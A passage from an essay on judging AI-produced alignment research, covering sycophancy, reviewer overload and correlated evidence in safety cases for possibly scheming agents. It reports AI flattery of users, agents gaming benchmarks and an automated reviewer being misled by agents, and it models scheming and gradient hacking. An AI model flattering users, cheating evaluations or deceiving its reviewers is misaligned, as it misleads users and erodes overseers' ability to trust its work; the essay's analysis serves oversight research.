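One of Petrov and colleagues' experiments suggests that deference to the user doesn't fully explain why models accept false statements. They asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with one of their false statements, and then asked it to prove the theorem it had apparently written. If models accepted false statements mainly because a user had asserted them, the acceptance rate should have fallen. Instead it rose by up to 15.6 points. An AI system that builds an alignment theory over many steps might therefore accept its own earlier mistakes too readily, even with no human in the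 conversation.

### People who thought they had made a breakthrough

Some users have come to believe that they made discoveries that weren't real. In August 2025 the New York Times reported the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto. After three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, he was convinced that he had found a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him that it was. He began to lose faith in the theory when he described it to another company's chatbot, which told him that it was very unlikely to be true.

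In a July 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Justis Mills addressed people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. He noted that they had often also "discovered" a new framework for AI alignment with its help, typically one involving evolution or recursion. In September, another LessWrong writer, eggsyntax, advised people with an AI-assisted breakthrough to show it to a fresh model without saying it was theirs, which is an informal version of the test with no author.

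We can't tell from these stories how common the problem is, and they mostly concern people with little training in the field. Professional researchers know more and have colleagues who will tell them when an idea is bad. But a mathematician could check Brooks's theory, while a professional with a conceptual proposal may have only colleagues from the same school of thought to ask, and they may like the idea for the same reasons the researcher does.

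### Is it easy to train away?

Some people think sycophancy is a superficial problem. A commenter on Wentworth's post found it very easy to imagine ways to reduce it, such as rewriting a request several times so that each version implies that the asker holds a different opinion, then averaging the answers. The commenter thought the main question was how foolish the people in charge would be, since anyone who wanted honest answers could get them.

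Results from the newest models give this view some support. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic, assessing its own product, says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging.

Attempts by outside researchers have had mixed results. Petrov and colleagues told models to check that a problem was correct before solving it, which lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. But the gains came mostly from responses that solved the original, true problem without clearly telling the user that the statement was false. If an assistant quietly repaired a researcher's argument this way, she would still believe the broken version. Petrov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on examples, 90% of which showed how to handle a false statement, but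 its rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) used reinforcement learning and got a much larger change, though not entirely the one they wanted. They trained a small model on 3,026 pairs of mathematical statements, each containing a true statement from a research paper and a corrupted copy, and rewarded it only for correctly labelling a statement as true or false. They tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements.

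| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements rejected | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| True statements rejected | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| No verdict given | 38.0% | 0.25% |

Before training, the model couldn't tell true statements from false ones at all. Afterwards it could, to some extent, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Cheng and colleagues say that it became a more sceptical mathematician rather than a better one. Its score on a test made up entirely of false statements rose from 40% to 87%, but they warn that this can mislead, because a model that calls everything false would score 100%. The same caution applies to the BrokenArXiv scores above. On that benchmark's own sycophancy test, their model improved only from about 15% to 19%, a gain that could be due to chance.

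If such a reviewer had the same rates on a set of alignment proposals of which 5% were sound, about 11% of the proposals it accepted would be sound, and it would reject half of the sound ones. These figures come from a small model in a short technical report, so they may not show the limit of what training can do. But they show why a fall in agreement isn't enough evidence that a model's judgement has improved.

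People who doubt that sycophancy is easy to fix can also point out that Cheng and colleagues knew which statements were false. Alignment theory has no comparable list of false statements, and Carlsmith notes that the field has few examples of the work that developers want and few experts who can give feedback. When a model endorses a researcher's argument, it may be flattering the researcher, or the argument may be right. A rater who already believes the argument will reward the endorsement either way.

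Averaging a model's verdicts over different askers, or training it to give them all the same verdict, reduces the part of its error that depends on who asks. Developers can do this without knowing which verdicts are correct. Neither method reduces errors that the model makes for everyone, such as repeating a mistaken view that most of its raters held. A model trained to give everyone the same verdict could also meet that requirement by praising every proposal equally.

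Even the part that depends on the asker may be hard to remove completely. An argument in alignment theory relies on concepts that reflect its author's assumptions, so rewriting it in a rival's vocabulary may change what it claims, and a different verdict might then be justified.

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether a model is merely agreeing with the user, because a model should change its verdict when a user gives it a good reason. If a theorist answers an objection and the model withdraws it, the model may have been persuaded by a good reply or may have given in to pressure. To tell which, someone has to judge the reply, and that is the kind of judgement people wanted the model's help with. Training a model to make only the right changes requires the same judgement, while penalising every change of verdict would make the model stubborn.

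### Rival schools, each with its own assistant

Sycophancy could do particular harm in a field whose researchers already disagree about fundamentals. Suppose a researcher thinks her school's main idea has a 50% chance of being right, and her AI assistant endorses it. If she trusts the assistant as she would a colleague who endorses 90% of correct ideas and 30% of wrong ones, she will raise her estimate to 75%. A researcher from a rival school, whose assistant endorses an incompatible idea, raises his estimate from 50% to 75% in the same way. At most one of the ideas is right, so at least one of the researchers is now further from the truth. If the assistant endorses 90% of its users' correct ideas but also 80% of their wrong ones, each researcher should have moved only to 53%.

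Researchers usually discover mistakes in their views by arguing with people who disagree. They may do this less when they can talk to an AI assistant, which is quicker and more pleasant than arguing with a hostile colleague. When researchers from opposing schools of thought do meet, each side will have longer and more polished arguments than before, and neither will have much reason to think that its own assistant was the biased one.

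A developer about to build a more powerful system only has to persuade its own alignment team, not the rival school, and the team's members may share an outlook and use the same assistant. The team could protect itself a little by presenting its favourite proposal to the assistant as a rival's work, asking for the strongest case against it, and showing the result to people who really do disagree. The assistant's bias would then work against the proposal. The assistant would probably object to a sound proposal too, so people would still have to decide whether any of the objections was fatal.

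## Whether reviewers can keep up with the volume

Deciding whether an objection is fatal takes time because someone has to read the proposal carefully. The calculations so far used a fixed detection rate for each reviewer, but that rate depends partly on how long the reviewer can spend on each paper. If AI systems write papers faster than people can read them, reviewers might miss more errors even when the papers are no more deceptive than before.

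### Ten reviewers and 400 papers

Suppose an alignment programme has ten qualified reviewers, each of whom can read five papers a month carefully. Together they can review 50 papers a month, which is enough if the programme produces 40. If AI agents raise the output to 400, the reviewers can either read one paper in eight carefully or read them all, spending an eighth as long on each.

The table compares the choices using the earlier formula for the share of accepted papers that are sound. It assumes that 5% of the papers are sound, that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones they read, and that they catch 90% of the flawed ones when they read carefully and 60% when they hurry.

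| Papers and how reviewers handle them | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, read all carefully | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| 400, read 50 carefully and discard 350 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 32% |
| 400, read 50 carefully and use 350 unread | 19.8 | 337.3 | 6% |
| 400, read all in a hurry | 18.0 | 152.0 | 11% |

Discarding the unread papers is the safest choice, but it throws away nearly 18 of the 20 sound ones, so the programme gains almost nothing from the extra output. It may also be hard to stick to, because the agents can read all 400 papers, and next month's papers may build on results that no person has checked.

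Reviewers who read many papers hurriedly find eight times as many sound ones as reviewers who read a few carefully. A researcher looking for ideas might be happy with that, but most of the accepted papers would be flawed, which is a problem for a developer who has to rely on them.

The argument depends on the 60% figure, which is invented. If reviewers could catch 90% of flaws in an eighth of the time, there would be no capacity problem. That is plausible for blatant errors but much less so for a missing objection, such as the toddler in the self-driving car, which may occur to a reader only after they have thought for a while.

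The calculation also keeps the number of reviewers fixed. In an ordinary academic field, the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers, because the people who write papers also review them. AI weakens this link. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that open archives are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author. If authors write twice as many papers and review no more than before, each paper gets half as much attention from reviewers.

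### What forums and archives have seen

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI-written papers on alignment theory appear each month. The nearest figures come from LessWrong, where researchers publish a lot of alignment theory. When LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI-written posts in March 2025, a moderator said that the site received four or five a day and that they were evidently much worse than the rest. Under the policy, first-time writers could not use AI text, and established users who wrote with AI help were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 100 minutes on a 5,000-word post. One moderator was trying to spend only a few minutes on each new user.

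In another discussion, a moderator reported about a dozen such posts a day. The team skimmed and rejected them in 5 to 15 minutes in total, at most a little over a minute each, because evaluating all the ideas would have taken hours. In early 2026, LessWrong began to allow AI text in labelled blocks and extended automatic rejection to established users whose posts score above a threshold on an AI-text detector.

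These counts cover posts on every subject, and the moderators were deciding what to publish, not whether an argument was right. Still, the counts show that moderators who received large amounts of theoretical writing soon stopped trying to judge the ideas in much of it.

The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main forum, also hosts discussion of AI safety and is more permissive. It requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but leaves readers to decide what to read. The forum's team had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. One daily reader complained in *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed* that even going through the titles was tiring.

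Some archives have restricted the kinds of paper that resemble conceptual research. In November 2025 the social science archive SocArXiv paused submissions on AI topics for about three months to relieve its moderators. Its director, Cohen (2026), lists "theories about the future of AI" among the work it turned away. A month earlier arXiv, the largest archive of preprints (papers shared before peer review), stopped considering computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that it was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month" and that language models had made them easy to produce.

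Much conceptual alignment research would count as position papers, which argue for a view. arXiv in effect handed the judging of such papers to journals and conferences, which now have to find the reviewers.

The largest figures concern science in general. According to Boboris, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while the other categories doubled. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* puts the number of volunteer moderators at 150 to 300. That is about 135 to 270 papers each for the month, though moderators only screen papers and don't review them in depth.

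A single month can be unrepresentative, however. Xataka also reports 270,685 submissions for January to September 2026, up 30% on the same months of 2025. The first eight months averaged about 28,800 submissions a month, and September was 40% above that.

Smaller venues have grown quickly too. The engineering archive engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 posted preprints, up from about 640 the year before, and attributes the increase partly to AI-generated spam. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) finds that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, but only 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

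More submissions need not mean worse ones, since AI also helps competent researchers work faster and write in a second language. The counts can also be wrong. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit noted that submissions in one branch of theoretical physics seemed to have roughly doubled around December 2025. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang (2026) confirmed counts of 780 for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, a rise of about half, but noticed that the search dated each paper by its latest version. Papers revised in a later month are counted in that month instead of their original one, so the search undercounts past months.

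The growth is nonetheless too widespread to be only an artefact, and archives wouldn't turn away whole categories of paper if their moderators could keep up. None of these figures measures how many flawed arguments alignment experts have accepted for lack of time.

### What a hurried reader goes by

Readers without time to follow an argument look for signs of quality, and good prose used to be one of them because confused authors usually wrote confusing sentences. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* describes a 2025 analysis of arXiv papers that the archive's founder, Paul Ginsparg, worked on. Authors who seemed to use AI produced 33% more papers than those who didn't. The analysis concluded that features such as complex language were becoming unreliable indicators of merit just as the quantity of work was rising.

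An interviewee told Data & Society that fluent writing could even become a sign of weak work rather than good work, because it can hide a lack of substance. The same account describes moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now see polished papers, full of citations, that mean nothing. These papers are often impossible to spot without more careful reading.

A commenter under *Looks Like it is Happening…* kept a folder of such papers in one small area of physics, where their number rose from about one a month to one a week during 2025. Their explanations of why the new idea mattered grew more coherent, but the logic was missing from the middle, where the authors should have justified the idea. Someone who reads only the introduction and conclusion will see the paper's best parts.

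This commenter and the people who complained about empty posts did find the problems, so these are examples of work that fails under careful reading. That is less dangerous than flawed work that survives it, but the difference matters less when reviewers can't read carefully. A developer's reviewers could accept an argument with a gap that any of them would have found if they had spent an afternoon on it.

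Haste may also increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. On this point, Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Kate Goddard and colleagues. That review appeared in a medical informatics journal, long before anyone had to review papers by language models. It makes the worry reasonable, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for a philosopher or computer scientist reading an argument about alignment.

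Mathematicians report a related strain even though they can check proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that going through each day's new papers has become impossible without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. He complains that AI-written papers often explain things badly, and says that human understanding matters as well as correctness. Although a mathematical proof can be right even if few people understand it, nobody can confirm that an argument in conceptual alignment research is right without understanding it, so papers that people haven't understood remain unchecked.

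### Why more papers may add little evidence

Bowkis and colleagues warn that a developer can't rely on the number of papers to make up for hurried reading if the papers share an assumption. In that case, a few mistakes could matter even if hundreds of papers all suggest that the next AI agent isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but a small model shows how much could depend on the shared assumption.

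Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that the agent is scheming. Each of ten papers then reports a result that is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the developer can multiply the ten ratios to get 59,049, so the odds of scheming fall to about 1 to 236,000, or a probability of about 0.0004%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the tests come out favourable as often as they would for a safe agent, whether or not this one is scheming. The results then provide no information. The odds of scheming after *n* favourable papers are

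¼ × (*q* + (1 − *q*) / 3ⁿ)

where *q* is the chance that the shared theory is false. For ten papers and *q* = 0.1, the probability of scheming is about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times as high as the developer would calculate by treating the papers as independent.

| Favourable papers | Probability of scheming if papers are independent | Probability if all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
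| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

The first three papers account for most of the reduction in the probability. After the fifth, another 95 papers of the same kind reduce it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because they can't make the shared theory any more likely to be true.

The 2.4% depends on how the tests fail. If favourable results turn up only two-thirds as often when the theory is false as they would for a safe agent, ten in a row are good evidence that the theory holds, and the probability of scheming drops to about 0.05%. But the probability model is too optimistic if the theory is more likely to fail for a scheming agent than for a safe one. That seems quite possible, since a theory that researchers developed by studying ordinary models may not fit one that is hiding something. If the theory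 has a 50% chance of failing for a scheming agent and never fails in a way that makes a safe agent look dangerous, ten favourable papers leave the probability of scheming at about 11%.

Real papers will usually be partly independent of one another. Human researchers share assumptions too, so this isn't unique to AI-generated research. Automation makes the problem more pressing because it adds papers much faster than it adds independent ways of being right.

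Under this model, the developer would do better to examine the assumption than to commission more papers that rely on it. If one careful investigation reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 2%, the probability of scheming would fall from 2.4% to 0.5%. Dividing the ten papers between two unrelated theories, each with a 10% chance of being false, would instead lower it to about 0.3%.

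Someone first has to find the shared assumption, and this is the step that volume makes hardest. Among 40 papers there are 780 pairs that might depend on each other, and among 400 there are 79,800, about a hundred times as many. Checking pairs may not be enough, because Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and 400 papers contain more than ten million groups of three.

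The dependencies can also change suddenly. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, many papers assume that an agent can't do "gradient hacking", or manipulate its own training. If a new agent learns to do it, all those papers fail at once. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, diagrams used in safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a diagram would make the calculation above routine, but people would still have to know which links to draw.

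### Reading less

Scientists have never read everything in their fields, and unread papers may be no great loss to someone who wants a single good proposal. Unlike arXiv, which receives papers from strangers, an AI developer runs its own agents and can ask them for ten papers instead of 400.

A safety assessment is different because the unread papers may contain evidence that the agent is unsafe. Suppose a test comes out favourable 75% of the time for a safe agent and 25% of the time for a scheming one, the same 3 to 1 ratio as before. If the developer's research agents run 100 such tests on a scheming agent, about 25 will come out favourable. That is more than enough to fill a report on the ten "most important" results, and anyone who reads only those ten will see what they would have seen if the agent were safe.

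This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the agent picking the papers rates results as more interesting when they fit what it expects. Bowkis and colleagues point out more generally that letting an agent select a few key papers avoids the difficulty of combining many, but requires trusting the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

Reviewers could pick papers at random instead. Carefully reading 50 random papers out of 400 would give them a fair idea of how common errors are, but they would probably miss a fatal error that occurred in just one paper, since they would have only a one in eight chance of reading it.

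Archives have turned mostly to reputation to filter submissions. Since January 2026, first-time authors on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Geekweek's *Coraz więcej artykułów naukowych to dzieło AI. Wydawcy wprowadzili nowe reguły*. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit papers with clear evidence of unchecked AI-generated text. In October it limited each person to two submissions a month. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on those too. It quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

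Such rules work on people because people have careers and a single reputation to protect. The rules work poorly for an automated research programme. All 400 papers may come from copies of one model, so knowing the author doesn't help anyone choose between them. When the developer replaces the model, its successor has no track record.

The signs of carelessness that arXiv looks for are among the easiest for AI systems to stop producing. The Insider mentions references to papers that don't exist and chatbot remarks left in the text. An audit by Columbia University researchers, published in *The Lancet* and described by The Next Web, found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and in 1 of every 277 in early 2026. A program can check whether a reference exists, but a paper with perfect references can still have a fatal flaw in its argument. Detectors of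 AI text, such as the one LessWrong uses, show whether AI wrote a paper, so they can't help to sort papers that are all by AI.

A better form of triage would screen papers by their content. Suppose a first screening passes 90% of sound papers and 10% of flawed ones. Of the 400 papers, 18 sound and 38 flawed ones would go on to the reviewers, who have time to read nearly all 56 carefully. If the reviewers catch 90% of the remaining flawed papers, they would accept about 16 sound papers and 4 flawed ones, so 81% of what they accept would be sound, which is far better than any row of the first table.

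The result holds only if the screening and the reviewers miss different errors. If they miss the same ones, the reviewers accept all 38 flawed papers that pass the screening, and only 30% of the accepted papers are sound. AI could do the screening at almost any volume, but a system trained on the reviewers' past decisions might be especially likely to miss the same errors they do.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", a way to condense a large body of research. An agent would periodically write a small number of new papers that capture what the whole body has taught. A second agent, which sees only these new papers, would then try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Developers could score the new papers by how accurate these predictions are and train the first agent to raise that score. If 400 papers were condensed to ten, each of the ten reviewers could read every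 new paper carefully in two months. A safety assessment would also have fewer pieces of evidence to combine.

They list this as an idea for future research and report no test of it. The score measures whether the short version is faithful to the long one, not whether either is true. If all 400 papers rely on a false theory, a perfect compactification will reproduce their false conclusions. It might still help, because stating the shared theory could be the shortest way to let a reader predict 400 conclusions, and reviewers would then see in one place what all the papers depend on. But if the second agent is a copy of the first and already takes the theory for granted, the first can leave it out without lowering the score. Using a different model, or people, to make the predictions would reduce that risk.

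A simple average would also neglect rare results. If 395 of the papers conclude that the agent is safe and five report signs of scheming, a compactification that ignores the five will still let a reader predict almost 99% of the conclusions. Those five may be the ones the developer most needs to read. A better score would give extra weight to conclusions that would change the decision, but someone would have to decide which conclusions those are before reading the papers.

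## Whether the problem is worse for conceptual than for empirical research

Condensing 400 papers into ten would save reviewers a lot of reading, but they would still have to judge the ten. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to judge, because reviewers of empirical papers can also repeat an experiment or run a new one. Some of his readers think the difference is smaller, because someone always has to interpret the results. Empirical research may even be more dangerous in one respect, since a precise number can make a mistaken conclusion seem more authoritative than an argument would.

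### What experiments do for a field

Carlsmith's main evidence is that the sciences have a better record, and one reader of his essay offered an explanation. In any field, a few people are good at working out the truth from hints and indirect evidence, and many others don't believe them. In science, the few can keep gathering more direct evidence until the others give in. A geologist whose colleagues reject plate tectonics, for example, can collect more evidence from the middle of the Atlantic. A philosopher with a correct argument can't do this, so bad ideas in philosophy can last indefinitely, while the people who hold them keep their reputations, rise in the profession and hire others like themselves.

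If this explanation is right, researchers also learn from experiments whose judgement to trust. Conceptual alignment research lacks that evidence, which would explain why people could argue for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Christiano.

The record may exaggerate the contrast, however. When researchers find a way to test a philosophical question, people usually stop calling it philosophy, so the questions left in philosophy are the ones nobody has learned to test. Experimental fields can also be wrong for a long time, as physicists were about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues add that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise. At any given moment, researchers might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is correct or most of it is wrong.

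### Deciding what an experiment shows

The reader who expected companies to need AI that is good at conceptual work gave an example from neuroscience, where the reader had wanted to know how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers after releasing them. Some sources gave a figure of about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The shorter figure seemed to come from measuring how fast the messengers disappear from the gap between two nerve cells, on the assumption that reabsorption removes them. The reader thinks they mostly diffuse out of the gap. If so, the shorter figure is an accurate measurement of how fast the messengers leave the gap, but not of how long reabsorption takes.

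The reader then imagined Emma, an "Empirical Fundamentalist" who trusts only experiments and proofs. Emma repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most agree on 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result persists. She decides that biology is messy and that measurements depend on the method. She never thinks of the right explanation, because that would require noticing an unstated assumption. The reader expected some of Carlsmith's own examples of empirical alignment research to contain mistakes like this, but didn't know which ones.

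Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests diffusion, researchers can plausibly test the idea. For example, they could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the chemical disappears just as fast.

The reader answered that this leaves out the harder part. A scientist can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has missed something, but she can't check a claim that it has missed nothing. Carlsmith didn't see why this problem should be worse in alignment than elsewhere, at least for AIs that aren't scheming. A company that asks an AI for a better design than the transformer, for example, can test each suggestion but won't learn which good designs the AI left out.

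So both kinds of research depend on somebody thinking of the right objection. Once somebody has, an experiment can settle whether Emma's chemical diffuses away, but an objection to a conceptual argument only leads to more argument.

In alignment, though, researchers may not be able to run the experiment that would settle an objection. They often study a "model organism", a model they have deliberately given a fault. Bowkis and colleagues point out that someone has to judge how relevant such an experiment is to the next agent, whether the experiments covered a representative range of situations, and whether a new method improved the property of interest or only the score.

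Results from a model organism don't always carry over to other models. For example, one kind of detector recognised bad code from models deliberately trained to write it, but failed on Wen, Zhong and colleagues' approval-trained model. They could discover the failure because they had such a model and knew which of its programs were wrong. A developer that wants to know whether a detector will work on a more capable agent than any it has tested may not have a comparable model or know which of its outputs are wrong.

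### How numbers can mislead

Readers who know how often conceptual arguments fail may be wary of a new one. They may be less wary of an empirical result like "the method closed 97% of the gap". People can repeat that result from the paper in a summary, and then to a company's leaders, without mentioning the conditions under which it was true.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people who make decisions about AI safety trust numbers too much. It is plausible that they do, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

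Honest researchers can also produce misleading numbers. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5 points too high, because it is the luckiest of 150. Testing the winning method again would reveal the error. But if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, repeating it will only make people more confident in the mistake, as Emma's repetitions did.

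A numerical claim is easier to attack than a vague conceptual argument, because critics can ask exactly what the researchers measured. So numbers probably add to the danger mainly when the people who rely on them don't ask that question or don't have time to.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much expert ratings of research ideas change after somebody carries them out. The trial started with 43 proposals for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated the proposals. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each one to a researcher, who spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as datasets but not the core method. Then 58 experts reviewed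 the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea.

| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance.

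Reviewers of the written proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One called an AI idea hard to predict and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Part of the drop in scores came from six AI proposals that had promised evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

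This trial is good evidence for Carlsmith's view. If it had ended with the written proposals, the experts would have preferred the AI's ideas on every measure, and people have to rely on conceptual research while it is still at that stage. Still, the reviewers had to guess how an experiment would turn out, which differs from judging an argument because even perfect reasoning may not reveal the result. The ideas were also limited to prompting techniques and came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems.

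Finding out was expensive. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per idea, and computing and reviews cost extra. But it took at most three months and produced results that everyone could look at.

### When benchmarks decide what works

Agents can now run through this cycle much faster. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that imitates people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to use those labels to train a stronger model. The score is the share they recover of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

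Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so a fairer test is whether their methods work on other tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's preferences poorly and that the method itself may be sound.

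The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. In the coding task, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others. These tricks can raise the score without using the weak model's labels, so the resulting gains are not evidence of better supervision. The researchers had tried hard to remove such patterns but missed some.

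The researchers did catch the shortcuts, and the failure on coding, quickly and with fairly little effort. It is harder to judge whether a small language model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising a superintelligence. In the experiment, the researchers had the correct answers and could calculate the score, whereas nobody has the correct answers in the situation it imitates. More experiments with pairs of models might strengthen or weaken the analogy, but somebody still has to judge how far it holds. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which requires this kind of judgement.

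*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study of agents that train away known faults, took more precautions. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each of the ten faults, ran open-ended audits in simulated conversations and tried the methods on larger models. The improvements mostly held up in these tests.

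These precautions were necessary. When agents worked on improving a single benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so anyone who had looked only at that benchmark would have wrongly inferred a general improvement. Different tests could also give conflicting results. One method for reducing sycophancy, which the researchers had selected for novelty, did at least as well as the usual kind of method on the benchmarks but worse in the audits, so someone has to decide which result matters more.

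A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher, since the researchers know only about the cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed those cases. Still, the cheating broke explicit rules, and a reviewer could find evidence of it in the code or the agent's written reasoning, whereas a conceptual paper with an unstated false assumption breaks no such rule.

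The human comparison in this study also supports Carlsmith, because it suggests that even specialists often can't tell which ideas will work without testing them. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test an idea and revise it. The ideas covered seven of the faults. For three of those, no idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring was strict, since a method got zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas for all seven faults, but this wasn't a fair contest, because the agents could learn from each attempt and their result was the best of roughly 150.

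### Sound experiments with unsound conclusions

Agents do less well when no benchmark measures their success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the results.

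The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, fixed computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on tables, the agent gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim from a few examples.

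A rough calculation shows why it was a leap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good detector exists, and that each of six independent attempts would find it 10% of the time if it did. If a detector existed, all six would still fail about 53% of the time. Six failures should therefore lower the estimate only from 50% to about 35%.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and provided code to reproduce their results. Rerunning that code would presumably have produced the same numbers, because the mistake was in what the agent concluded from them. This supports Carlsmith's critics, because the reviewer exposed the error by thinking about the argument, as he would have had to with a conceptual paper.

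The agent's AI reviewer had made the same criticism before the agent finished, pointing out that failures with six hand-designed measures didn't show that no measure would work. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. We can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

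These papers also don't show that such errors escape notice. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions and easily saw what was wrong. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. There were only two papers, and the agents had to write a paper even if they had found nothing. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems on the question about tables.

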